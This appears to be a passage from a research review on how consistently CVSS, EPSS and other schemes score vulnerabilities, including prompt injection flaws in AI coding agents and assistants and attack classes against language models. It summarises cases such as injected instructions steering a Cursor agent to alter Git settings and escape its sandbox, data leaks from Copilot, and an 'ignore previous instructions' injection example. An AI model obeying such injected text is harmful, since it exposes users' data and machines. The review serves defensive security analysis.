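The same file gives the severity band that each participant's answers produced. The last column below, calculated from the number of participants in each band, is the chance that two participants picked at random would put the flaw in different bands.

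| Flaw | Reference score | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Pairs in different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected XSS | 6.1 (Medium) | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 63% |
| Stored XSS | 5.4 (Medium) | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 64% |
| SQL injection | 7.2 (High) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 61% |
| Server reveals its version | 5.3 (Medium) | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 49% |
| Acrobat PDF | 7.8 (High) | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
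| Chrome PDF | 8.8 (High) | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 53% |
| Banking app interception | 7.4 (High) | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 63% |
| Missing cookie protection | 6.1 (Medium) | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 68% |

Two of these, the server that reveals its version and the missing cookie protection, do no damage by themselves and only make other attacks easier. Both should therefore score 0 (None), but only 16 of 196 participants arrived at that rating. One person had already decided the severity should be Low and admitted choosing Physical as the Attack Vector to get that result.

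Wunder and colleagues describe an older experiment, *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (Holm and Afridi, 2015), in which 384 people scored flaws with CVSS version 2. Each scored three fixed flaws and seven random ones from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The resulting severity differed from the database's in 38% of cases, compared with 45% in the table above, although the flaws and the version of CVSS were different. Holm and Afridi suggested that CVSS should take account of a flaw's scope. Version 3.0 added a Scope metric, but people agreed on it less than on any other metric.

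### The same people nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 of the participants rescored two vulnerabilities they had scored before, mixed with two that were new to them. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of these participants gave different severity ratings the second time.

That figure apparently counts anyone who changed band on at least one of the two flaws. Of 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. The two figures are consistent, because if each rating has a 43% chance of changing, then 1 − 0.57² = 68% of people will change at least one. The share of ratings that changed ranged from 11 of 32 for the server that reveals its version to 15 of 27 for the missing cookie protection. Severity went up 27 times and down 24 times, so people were not becoming steadily stricter or more lenient.

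Two people in the main survey would put the same flaw in different bands about 58% of the time, across the same four flaws. A participant therefore disagreed with their own earlier rating about three quarters as often as with another person's. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from people rating inconsistently, rather than from some analysts always being stricter than others. If so, giving all the work to one analyst would not be enough to make a company's scores consistent. However, the 59 were volunteers and may not be typical of the 196.

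### Experience, education and the manual

Wunder and colleagues also checked which factors went with giving more of the reference answers. Years of working with CVSS made no detectable difference, and neither did how well participants thought they knew the documentation. Participants who used the documentation while scoring did better by about 0.4 standard deviations. Those who knew its rules better, as measured by seven questions, also gave more of the reference answers. All the factors together explained only 12% of the variation between participants.

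Many participants did not know the scoring rules, and about 30% had never read the documentation. When asked how they judge impact, 121 of 196 said they considered a realistic scenario, while only 65 gave FIRST's answer, a reasonable worst case. For attacks that need a particular configuration, 92 correctly said they assume the system is already configured that way, but 65 assumed the attacker must first set it up. Because of differences like these, two analysts can agree on every fact about a flaw and still score it differently.

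*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) looked more closely at education and experience. The researchers recruited 35 computer science students without security training, 19 security students, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None had scored flaws with CVSS version 3 before. Everyone attended the same introductory seminar and then had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from short descriptions. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it differed from that of FIRST's Special Interest Group. They left out Scope because even the group's experts were debating it.

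An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), gives average errors for each metric. For metrics with only two options, the average error is the share of wrong answers:

| Group | User Interaction wrong | Attack Complexity wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students without security training | 45% | 47% |
| Security students | 45% | 35% |
| Security professionals | 28% | 35% |

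Security knowledge clearly helped, but work experience added little to it. Allodi and colleagues could not distinguish professionals from security students on any metric except User Interaction. Among the 13 professionals who described their background, each extra year of experience cut the odds of an error by 14% for User Interaction and 20% for Privileges Required. Knowledge of attack techniques roughly halved the odds of an error for Attack Vector and Attack Complexity. These figures are tentative because the group was so small.

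The two studies seem to conflict about the effect of experience, possibly because Wunder and colleagues surveyed regular users of CVSS, while Allodi and colleagues tested newcomers to version 3. General experience may help newcomers picture how people use a product, but years of using CVSS without reading the manual may only reinforce habits.

Wunder and colleagues recommend that FIRST gather its guidance in one place, preferably in the online calculator. In their survey, 77% of participants used a calculator and about a quarter used the official documents. They also want FIRST to define Attack Vector and User Interaction more clearly, fundamentally rethink Scope (which CVSS 4.0 has since removed), and decide whether CVSS should cover weaknesses that do no damage on their own.

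### Do the disagreements matter?

A defender of CVSS can argue that most of these disagreements are small. Allodi and colleagues found that errors were usually a single step, such as Low instead of High, and changed the severity score only slightly. They describe an error of half a point in the score as within the accepted tolerance and an error of two points as enough to seriously misclassify a vulnerability.

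The reply is largely right about single answers. The next table shows each flaw's version 3.1 score recalculated with one disputed answer changed and the other reference answers kept the same.

| Flaw | Disputed answer | Participants' split | Scores | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome PDF | Attack Vector: Network or Local | 70 to 29 | 8.8 or 7.8 | Both High |
| Stored XSS | User Interaction: Required or None | 57 to 40 | 5.4 or 6.4 | Both Medium |
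| Reflected XSS | Scope: Unchanged or Changed | 59 to 38 | 5.4 or 6.1 | Both Medium |
| Banking app interception | Attack Vector: Network or Adjacent | 66 to 29 | 7.4 or 6.8 | High or Medium |
| Chrome PDF | Scope: Unchanged or Changed | 62 to 37 | 8.8 or 9.6 | High or Critical |
| SQL injection | Scope: Unchanged or Changed | 63 to 34 | 7.2 or 9.1 | High or Critical |

All of these changes are smaller than two points, although the last is close. But even a small change can move a vulnerability into a different severity band, as happened with the banking app, and many organisations set repair deadlines by band.

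People also differ on several answers at once, and the reply is weaker in those cases. Averaged over the eight flaws, the scores of two randomly chosen participants fell in the same band 41% of the time, in neighbouring bands 43% of the time, and at least two bands apart 16% of the time. Scores in neighbouring bands may differ by as little as 0.1 points. Scores at least two bands apart differ by too much to dismiss, since the gap is at least 2.1 points between Medium and Critical and larger in most other cases.

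Differences between analysts can change the ranking when each scores a different flaw, as often happens in a large organisation. Suppose one participant scores the SQL injection and another scores the stored XSS. The SQL injection has the higher reference score, 7.2 against 5.4. Based on the counts above, it would get the higher band about 46% of the time, tie with the stored XSS 35% of the time, and get the lower band 20% of the time.

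Real teams may do better than the participants, who worked alone from a paragraph of text. At their workplaces, a typical evaluation involved three people, and most participants said they asked a colleague when unsure. Discussion should remove some careless errors, but it will not help where most people make the same mistake, as with Scope for XSS, which 61% of participants got wrong.

The defender also replies that training and worked examples can narrow the gaps. This is plausible, especially for stored XSS, where the manual has a definite answer that many people don't know, but neither team compared a trained group with an untrained one. Everyone in the experiment by Allodi and colleagues had attended the seminar, and the professionals still got more than a quarter of the User Interaction answers wrong. Only about a dozen of the 196 participants in the other study had taken a FIRST course,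 too few to show whether it helped. People who had read the manual tended to score well, but that could be because careful people do both.

Training cannot supply missing facts either. Participants in the main survey commented 67 times that they lacked the context to judge an impact metric, compared with 8 times for Attack Vector. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a related problem from organisations that issue CVE numbers. One CVE can cover several attacks that differ in difficulty and damage, and scorers disagree over whether to rate the worst one or combine them all, so two different scores may both be defensible.

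### Version 4.0 and AI products

It is still unknown whether version 4.0 has made human raters more consistent. In *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024), Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU), where Wunder works, invited CVSS users to take part in a new experiment, which ran until early June that year. The project page, *Consistency of CVSS*, describes results only for version 3.1. No other controlled comparison of human raters using version 4.0 on ordinary software flaws appears to be public.

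There is one closely related experiment on AI. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They identified 48 threats and scored them with AIVSS. To test whether independent experts would reproduce their severity bands, they had eight raters score 25 threats, after two examples for calibration. The raters answered the base questions of CVSS 4.0 and also judged ten factors, such as the agent's autonomy and its use of tools. Each factor counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

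AIVSS = 0.97 × (B + T) / 2

where B is the CVSS base score and T is the total of the ten factors. The 0.97 reflects that the attacks had been demonstrated but not seen in real use.

This formula makes agreement on bands hard to interpret. It halves any disagreement about the CVSS base score, so a gap of two points becomes about one, and raters who disagree about the attack could still choose the same band. But it also adds ten more questions on which people can differ. For one threat, in which hostile content influences a purchase before the user approves it, Aviv and colleagues give B = 8.3 and T = 6.5, for a score of 7.2, or High. If a rater lowered a single factor by half a point, the score would be 6.9, or Medium, so raters who agree about nearly everything could land in different bands. With eight raters and one payment protocol, the experiment is also too narrow to show how analysts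 in general would score flaws in chatbots or email assistants.

No experiment comparable to the one with 196 users appears to exist for those products. Mansour Bahar and Wazan used language models to rate their 56 attacks, so their results don't measure agreement between people.

Some related work suggests that people agree better about what an attack did than about how bad it was. In *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents, three people independently judged 200 test cases. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.775 on whether the attack had succeeded but 0.505 on how useful the agent's work was. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Krippendorff's alpha for their severity ratings was −0.001, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts held different views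 of what an AI should do for someone in distress, so clearer instructions might not have increased their agreement. This study had only three raters and did not examine security flaws, but severity ratings for jailbreaks may depend on similar differences in values.

### What carries over to prompt injection

The disagreements about ordinary software may extend to prompt injection, because the three metrics that divided CVSS users closely match three questions that an indirect injection raises: whether a user took part, where the attack entered and which component it damaged. No one has tested this inference.

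For scoring User Interaction, the nearest parallel to indirect prompt injection is stored XSS, in which an attacker leaves hostile text somewhere and the harm occurs when the victim does something ordinary. Almost the same thing happens when an assistant summarises a poisoned web page at its owner's request, with the model in place of the browser. If 97 professionals split 57 to 40 on stored XSS, a familiar flaw with an official answer, they are unlikely to agree more about an unfamiliar flaw that has no official answer. They should disagree less about direct injection, because the attacker is the only person involved.

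For Attack Vector, the PDF flaws are the better guide. Suppose a coding assistant on a developer's laptop reads a file in a downloaded project, follows instructions hidden in it and gives the attacker full control of the laptop. An analyst who compares the assistant to Acrobat will choose Local, because it opened a file on the machine, while one who compares it to Chrome will choose Network, because the assistant itself downloaded the project. If both choose User Interaction Required and Scope Unchanged, the first analyst's score is 7.8 and the second's is 8.8. If the second analyst instead decides that no user took part and that the damage crossed a security boundary, the 8.8 rises to 10.0.

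Scope should be at least as hard to score for language model systems as for websites. A browser and a website are clearly separate programs, yet most participants missed the official Scope answer for XSS. An assistant may consist of a model from one company, an application from another and tools from several more, all acting with the user's permissions.

Scorers may disagree less in practice, because a company that scores many injections can write its own rules, and its analysts will know the product far better than the survey participants did.

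If the inference is right, some attack classes will be harder to rank than others. Suppose an attacker extracts a model's confidential design by sending queries to a public service. The attack clearly arrives over the network and involves no other user, so it scores 7.5 under version 3.1 if the damage stays within the service. The mail leak from the previous section scored 6.5 or 8.6, depending on two answers. The first analyst, who Scored it 6.5, might also choose Local because the mail program received the message and passed it to a separate assistant, and the score would then fall to 5.5. That analyst would rank the mail leak well below the extraction, while the other would rank it above.

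## Scores recorded in public vulnerability databases

Public databases hold more than a hundred thousand CVSS scores that people assigned in the course of their work. Two organisations have often scored the same flaw, so anyone can compare the two scores.

### Who scores a CVE

A CVE record starts with a numbering authority, an organisation that the CVE Program allows to issue CVE numbers. Microsoft is the authority for its own products. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, issues numbers for many smaller projects and for the AI code editor Cursor. The authority describes the flaw in a few sentences and usually adds a CVSS score. NIST's analysts may then add a second score in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and CISA sometimes supplies one too.

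Anyone who uses these records must choose between the scores. For example, *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) uses the issuer's score if there is one, otherwise CISA's, and the NVD's if neither is available. A study that reversed this order could rank the same flaws differently.

Second scores are becoming rarer because NIST cannot keep up with new CVEs. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added scores and other details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. In April 2025 they marked a large number of CVEs as deferred.

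NIST changed its practice more fundamentally on 15 April 2026. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in critical software or software the federal government uses, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database*. Other CVEs still enter the database, but without immediate analysis. NIST also no longer routinely scores flaws that the numbering authority has already scored, although users can ask it to. For many AI products, the only score will therefore come from the vendor, which has a commercial interest in how severe its flaws look.

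### Similar descriptions, different scores

In *The Flaw Within* (2023), Zhang, Cai and colleagues checked whether the NVD gives similar flaws similar scores. They collected 124,034 entries with CVSS version 3 scores and used a language model, BERT, to turn each description into numbers that reflect its meaning. They then used a clustering program to group similar descriptions of the same type of flaw. With another program, they picked out details that matter for scoring, such as "unauthenticated attacker", and split the groups so that all entries in a group shared these details. They called a group inconsistent if at least one entry's score differed from the rest.

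The researchers found 1,574 inconsistent groups containing 12,866 entries, or about 10% of the total. Not all of these entries' scores were necessarily wrong, because the count appears to include every entry in an inconsistent group, even if only one score stood out. A gap as small as 6.8 against 7.2 was enough to make a group inconsistent. The method was also only 79% accurate on 1,000 entries that two of the researchers had sorted by hand.

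Entries with identical descriptions give cleaner evidence because nobody has to judge whether they are similar. Of 2,234 groups of such entries, 528 (24%) had inconsistent scores.

In the groups of flaws with similar descriptions, a noticeable number of scores were about two points above or below the group's average. Two scores on opposite sides of the average would differ by about four points, enough to separate a Medium flaw from a Critical one.

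Privileges Required differed most often, in 49.5% of the inconsistent groups with similar descriptions and 38.6% of those with identical ones. In the identical groups, Integrity came next at 29.6%. Scope rarely differed, although it was the metric on which the 196 users in the experiment by Wunder and colleagues agreed least. This is probably because NVD analysts usually choose Unchanged when they cannot identify a crossed security boundary, a shared default that would make their scores consistent even if it were wrong.

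A group can be inconsistent because a description is wrong, even if every score is right. Three entries for the backup program HPE Data Protector had the same one-sentence description but scores of 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. Zhang and colleagues read the linked advisories and found three different flaws, each with a suitable score. Someone had probably copied the first description into the other two entries. In a group of cross-site scripting flaws, two entries did have wrong scores, because they listed User Interaction as None although the attacker had to persuade a user to click a link. The researchers examined only these two groups closely, so it is unclear how many of the 12,866 entries have a wrong score and how many have a wrong description.

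### Where GitHub and the NVD differ

The NVD publishes reports that compare the CVSS metric values chosen by its analysts with those chosen by each numbering authority. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 09/06/2025* (2025) covers 40 flaws, each with eight metrics. NVD and GitHub chose the same value in 245 of 320 cases, or 76.6%. But a score depends on all eight values, and all eight matched for only five of the 40 flaws. About five would be expected if each value had an independent 76.6% chance of matching, since 0.766⁸ is about 0.12.

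GitHub and the NVD disagreed most about Attack Complexity, which they scored differently for at least 14 flaws. In at least 11 of these, GitHub chose High and the NVD chose Low. The NVD usually explained that its analyst found no need for precise timing, secret information or intercepted traffic. GitHub may have known of an obstacle that the public description left out. The NVD also changed Attack Vector from Local to Network for at least six flaws, and in one case gave "lack of available Information" as the reason.

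Much of this disagreement is therefore about facts, so clearer metric definitions would not remove it. Neither organisation's answers are an obvious standard for judging the other's, because the numbering authority usually knows the product better but the NVD's analysts have no stake in it.

### Prompt injection in assistants and coding agents

Two prompt injection flaws have scores from both a CVE numbering authority and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data without the user clicking anything. CVE-2026-26268, in Cursor, let an injected instruction make the AI agent change the settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Git would later run the attacker's commands outside the sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain the agent. The vulnerability database GCVE lists both scores for EchoLeak (GCVE, 2025) and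 for the Cursor flaw.

| Metric | EchoLeak, Microsoft | EchoLeak, NVD | Cursor, GitHub | Cursor, NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low | **High** | **Low** |
| Privileges Required | None | None | **High** | **Low** |
| User Interaction | None | None | None | None |
| Scope | **Changed** | **Unchanged** | Changed | Changed |
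| Confidentiality | High | High | High | High |
| Integrity | **Low** | **None** | High | High |
| Availability | None | None | High | High |
| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) | 8.0 (High) | 9.9 (Critical) |

The numbering authorities rate EchoLeak as worse than the Cursor flaw, while the NVD rates them in the opposite order. A security team's order of repairs would therefore depend on which source it follows.

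For EchoLeak, changing only Scope to Unchanged would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2, and changing only Integrity to None would lower it to 8.6. Neither Microsoft nor NVD explains its choices in the record. The public description is one sentence about an attacker who can "disclose information over a network", and it includes nothing about altered data or a crossed boundary. An NVD analyst who had only that sentence would normally choose Unchanged and None. Microsoft knows how Copilot moves data between mail, documents and the model, so it may have had good reasons for its choices.

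The NVD added its score on 10 July 2025, a month after Microsoft's, according to CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Other databases then copied one of the two scores. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 9.3, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives 7.5.

In the Cursor case, changing Attack Complexity alone from High to Low would raise GitHub's score from 8.0 to 9.1, and making the same change to Privileges Required alone would raise it to 8.5. The NVD often made these changes to GitHub's ratings in the comparison report. Privileges Required is hard to score because it depends on where the attack starts. Someone who hides instructions in a file that the agent will read needs no account, which suggests None and a score of 10.0. A scorer who starts from an agent the attacker already controls may count the agent's own access as a privilege.

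Microsoft scored another prompt injection flaw, CVE-2025-53773, at 7.8. The flaw let an attacker run code on a developer's computer through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The title refers to "remote" code execution, but the description has the attacker executing code "locally", and Microsoft set Attack Vector to Local and User Interaction to Required. GCVE shows no separate NVD score.

Two Cursor flaws from 2026, together called DuneSlide, could let an attacker break out of the sandbox and run any command on the developer's computer through an ordinary-looking prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026). Both flaws scored 9.8, or 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. NVD's record for one of them shows that GitHub set the version 4.0 attack vector to Network and user interaction to None, although the user has to enter a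 "benign prompt" and version 4.0 offers Passive for ordinary use of this kind.

If Microsoft had also chosen Network and None, its Copilot flaw would have scored 9.8 instead of 7.8. The two-point gap between these flaws may therefore come entirely from different scoring habits.

Some gaps come from different versions or types of score. GitHub gave another Cursor flaw, CVE-2026-22708, a version 4.0 score of 7.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*. That score includes a threat metric, which lowers it because nobody had reported an exploit. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) leaves out the threat metric and gives 9.2. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* gives 9.8 under version 3.1 without naming the scorer. The version 3.1 score rates Attack Complexity as Low, while GitHub's version 4.0 score rates it as High. In a list sorted by score, this flaw could rank well below DuneSlide or level with it,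 depending on the score used.

Among base scores alone, the widest gap is 2.2 points, for CVE-2026-12537 in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The attacker plants a configuration file, which resembles prompt injection but is not a clear example of it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists 10.0 under version 4.0 and 7.8 under version 3. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) gives Google's version 4.0 answers in full, including Network for Attack Vector and High for damage to other systems. Action1's *CVE-2026-12537* lists the vector as Local alongside the 7.8. CVSS users were also divided between Network and Local when scoring the malicious PDFs.

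### From records to a ranking of classes

These scores are weak evidence of how severe prompt injection is as a class. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a risk assessment of a medical system, uses one CVE to represent direct injection and another to represent indirect injection. The result depends heavily on which CVE the assessor picks. Among the flaws above, the exploitability sub-score is 3.9 for EchoLeak, 1.8 for the GitHub Copilot flaw, and 1.3 or 3.1 for the Cursor flaw with two scores. Indirect injection could therefore look very easy or fairly hard to exploit, depending on which of these flaws represents it.

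A single record can also cover several classes of attack. CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), another flaw in Microsoft Copilot, combined automatic execution of an attacker's prompt, theft of data and lasting changes to the assistant's memory. CyAN's *Week 35* (2026) gives it a score of 8.8, which covers both an injection and the poisoning of stored knowledge without separating them.

The records are also unrepresentative of attacks on language models, because a CVE identifies a flaw in a product. EchoLeak fits that format well, since Microsoft could name the product and fix it. Jailbreaks fit less well because they often work on models from several companies, and their wording can change from day to day. The developer may also treat a jailbreak as a limit of the model's safety training rather than a particular defect to repair.

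A jailbreak also fits CVSS badly. Suppose a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a weapon. No private data leaks, no files change and the service keeps running, so an analyst could rate all three impacts as None, which gives a score of 0. Another analyst might count the forbidden answer as a limited loss of integrity, for a score of 5.3 if the attack is easy and needs no account. Neither score reflects the possible harm to people outside the system.

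Poisoned training data is hard to record in a vulnerability database because there may be no faulty version to name and no corrected version to install. The hostile examples may sit in a public dataset that many developers have used, and it may be impossible to tell which models learned the hidden behaviour. A poisoned model file that one company distributes is easier to identify, so a CVE could cover some attacks of this class.

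If most injections that damage a product can get a CVE and most jailbreaks cannot, injection will look more common than jailbreaking in the databases, however often attackers use each. Average scores for injection are also biased upward, because people are more likely to report an injection that steals data than one that slants a summary. All the injection flaws described above have scores of at least 7.2, but a slanted summary would score 4.3.

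Numbering authorities also decide when a flaw enters the records. Google published its advisory for the Gemini CLI flaw on 24 April 2026 with the maximum score of 10.0 but no CVE number, according to VPN Central's *Google fixes critical Gemini CLI flaw that could execute commands*. The flaw received a CVE number on 24 June, so a count of CVEs in May would have missed it.

### Do high scores predict exploitation?

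CVSS scores are a poor guide to which ordinary software flaws attackers will use. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci found in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014) that fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was about as effective as choosing flaws at random. Published exploit code was a better sign of danger, and the sale of an exploit on criminal markets was better still. The result is evidence against CVSS as a measure of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, but not as a measure of severity.

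FIRST offers a separate tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each day the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. The estimate comes from a machine-learning model and is based on facts about the flaw, such as its vendor, its age and whether exploit code is public. The model was trained on past exploitation attempts, many of them detected by security companies' network sensors.

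The next table gives EPSS estimates for six of the flaws in AI products. The percentile is the share of all CVEs with an equal or lower estimate. CVE-2025-59252 is another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with the same eight CVSS metric values that Microsoft gave EchoLeak (STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025)). The estimates for the last two flaws come from Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22708* and Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-12537*.

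| Flaw | CVSS base scores | EPSS | EPSS percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 9.3 or 7.5 | 7.2% | 94 |
| GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) | 7.8 | 12.1% | 94 |
| Cursor (CVE-2026-26268) | 8.0 or 9.9 | 0.7% | 53 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-59252) | 9.3 | 0.5% | 40 |
| Cursor (CVE-2026-22708) | 9.2 or 9.8 | 0.07% | 20 |
| Gemini CLI (CVE-2026-12537) | 10.0 or 7.8 | 0.1% | 3 |

The flaws rank very differently by CVSS score and by EPSS probability. The Gemini CLI flaw has the highest CVSS score but the lowest EPSS percentile. The GitHub Copilot flaw has the highest EPSS probability despite a fairly low CVSS score. Microsoft answered the CVSS questions the same way for both Microsoft 365 Copilot leaks, but one has about 14 times the EPSS probability of the other.

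The probabilities were estimated on different days, which makes them hard to compare. An estimate of 0.1% put the Gemini CLI flaw in the 3rd percentile, while 0.07% put a Cursor flaw in the 20th, so the percentile that corresponds to a given probability must have changed between the two dates. Percentiles are safer to compare, but they can also change over time.

It is also unclear whether either order is right, because there is almost no evidence of what attackers did. CISA recorded no exploitation for EchoLeak, the GitHub Copilot flaw or CVE-2026-26268, but it made each assessment within three days of publication. Later attacks could easily have escaped notice, because network sensors can recognise a known sequence of hostile commands, but a prompt injection may look like ordinary text in an email, and an attacker can reword it each time.

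EPSS scores are particularly hard to interpret for hosted services. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so once Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak there, customers had no vulnerable version left to update. In November 2026, more than a year later, EPSS still gave EchoLeak a 7.2% probability of attempted exploitation. That score may be correct, because people may keep trying an attack that no longer works, but Copilot customers can learn very little from it about their own risk.

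No equivalent of EPSS appears to exist for jailbreaks, data poisoning or model extraction. To build one, researchers would need a stable identifier for each attack and a record of when people tried it. Jailbreaks rarely have such identifiers, and two people could disagree about whether a reworded prompt is a new attack. A poisoning attempt may not be visible until someone uses the trigger. The best records of jailbreaks and extraction attempts are probably in model developers' private logs, where outside researchers cannot count them.

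## Scoring systems applied to attacks on language models

CVE records cover too few kinds of attack to rank the classes, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored 56 published attacks instead. These attacks fall into seven types: white-box jailbreaks (the attacker can see inside the model), black-box jailbreaks (the attacker can only send prompts), prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, membership inference, and poisoning, which includes backdoors. Evasion means changing a text slightly so that a model misjudges it, for example by swapping letters in an insult to get it past a filter.

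The label "model extraction" is misleading here. All eight attacks under it extract training data, personal details or users' prompts, and none recovers a model's design or parameters. One paper on leaks of personal data appears under both model extraction and membership inference.

### Four systems and three raters

Mansour Bahar and Wazan used CVSS 3.1, SSVC (the decision tree that ends in an action) and two older systems, DREAD and OWASP Risk Rating.

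Microsoft developed DREAD, which scores an attack by averaging ratings from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. A score below 4 is Low, and 7 or more is High. Only damage and affected users measure severity. The other three measure likelihood, so an easy attack that does little harm can outscore a hard one that does a lot.

OWASP Risk Rating scores likelihood and impact separately before combining them. In the study's version, likelihood is the mean of two averages, one of four scores for the attackers (skill, motivation, opportunity and numbers) and one of four scores for the weakness (how easy it is to find, how easy it is to exploit, how aware defenders are, and how hard the attack is to detect). Impact is the mean of a technical average (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and a business average (money, reputation, legal compliance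 and privacy). The study multiplies likelihood by impact and reports the product divided by ten.

For example, one of the injections tells a model to ignore its previous instructions:

| Group | Marks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 6, 8, 7, 5 | 6.50 |
| Weakness | 6, 8, 6, 6 | 6.50 |
| Technical impact | 3, 8, 3 | 4.67 |
| Business impact | 6, 8, 4, 4 | 5.50 |

Likelihood is 6.5, impact is 5.08 and their product is 33, which the study reports as 3.3.

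Mansour Bahar and Wazan used three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity) to do the scoring. They reasoned that scoring by hand could take months or years, and that human raters might be biased. For each question they averaged the three answers, rounded the result to the nearest option, and calculated the score from the rounded answers. They also read the models' explanations and questioned any that looked mistaken.

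### Results by type and by system

To see how well each question separates attacks, the study measures how much its answers vary. For marks out of 10 it uses the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation / mean

For questions with fixed options, such as those in CVSS, it uses entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of attacks that received each answer. H is 0 if all eight attacks in a type get the same answer, and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. For poisoning, Attack Complexity was High for six attacks and Low for two, so H is 0.81. User Interaction was None for all eight, so H is 0.

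Answers to most questions varied little. The coefficient of variation for damage was below 10% in five of the seven attack types. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 had a published proof of concept, which is one of the SSVC criteria. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing systems cannot distinguish attacks on language models well enough. They attribute this to the systems' focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, their lack of context and their small number of options. They would like future systems to include misinformation, loss of trust and attack success rates.

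The study gives no average score for each type, but its published scores are enough to calculate one:

| Type | DREAD | CVSS | OWASP Risk Rating | SSVC "Immediate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 6.83 | 7.71 | 2.84 | 6 of 8 |
| Black-box jailbreak | 7.23 | 7.04 | 3.35 | 6 of 8 |
| Prompt injection | 7.13 | 7.14 | 3.45 | 7 of 8 |
| Evasion | 7.03 | 6.90 | 2.79 | 7 of 8 |
| Model extraction | 7.03 | 7.48 | 3.63 | 8 of 8 |
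| Membership inference | 6.75 | 8.15 | 3.65 | 6 of 8 |
| Poisoning | 7.15 | 7.18 | 4.15 | 7 of 8 |

Membership inference ranks first by CVSS and last by DREAD, although the same three models scored the same eight attacks under both systems. Treating DREAD, CVSS and OWASP Risk Rating as three raters of seven attack classes gives a Kendall's W of 0.31, slightly below the average of 0.33 for three random rankings. SSVC cannot resolve this disagreement because 47 of the 56 attacks fell into its most urgent category.

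Even within CVSS, the ranking of attack classes depends on the summary statistic used. By median score, model extraction drops from third to last and evasion rises from last to joint second.

### Does low variation mean a bad scale?

The study's main evidence is the variation in scores within each attack type, which does not show whether a scoring system can rank the types. A scale that gave every poisoning attack a 9 and every evasion attack a 3 would have a coefficient of variation of zero within each type, yet it would separate the two types perfectly.

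A better measure is the share of variation in scores that lies between attack types. In the published scores, this share is 7% for DREAD, 16% for CVSS and 47% for OWASP Risk Rating, compared with about 11% if the 56 scores were sorted into seven groups at random. The study's conclusion therefore holds for DREAD and largely for CVSS, but not for OWASP Risk Rating, which separates the types. Under OWASP Risk Rating, poisoning attacks score clearly higher than the rest, and white-box jailbreaks and evasion attacks score clearly lower.

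The CV also exaggerates variation when marks are close to zero. For white-box jailbreaks, the availability marks run from 1 to 4 with a mean of 2, which gives a CV of 55.9%. Adding 5 to every mark would leave the gaps between attacks unchanged but cut the CV to 16%. At least one published CV is wrong. The study reports 21.06% for the reproducibility of prompt injection and treats it as a sign of real differences, but the eight marks it lists (9, 8, 9, 8, 9, 8, 6 and 6) give 14.8%.

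The low variation in scores may also be accurate. Nearly all the attacks had a proof of concept, as expected in a study that favoured recent research and practical demonstrations. Most target models that people reach over the internet, so Network is probably the right answer for them. The attacks were also not tied to a particular hospital, bank or mail system, so there was little to distinguish them on the impact questions. The study has no independent measure of harm, which would be needed to show whether the scales are too blunt or the attacks are about equally severe.

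### What the averages hide

The study's appendix lists each model's own scores. These are the average CVSS scores for four of the types:

| Type | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 | Perplexity | Combined answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 8.30 | 7.24 | 6.30 | 7.71 |
| Black-box jailbreak | 8.13 | 7.59 | 6.50 | 7.04 |
| Prompt injection | 6.64 | 8.69 | 6.50 | 7.14 |
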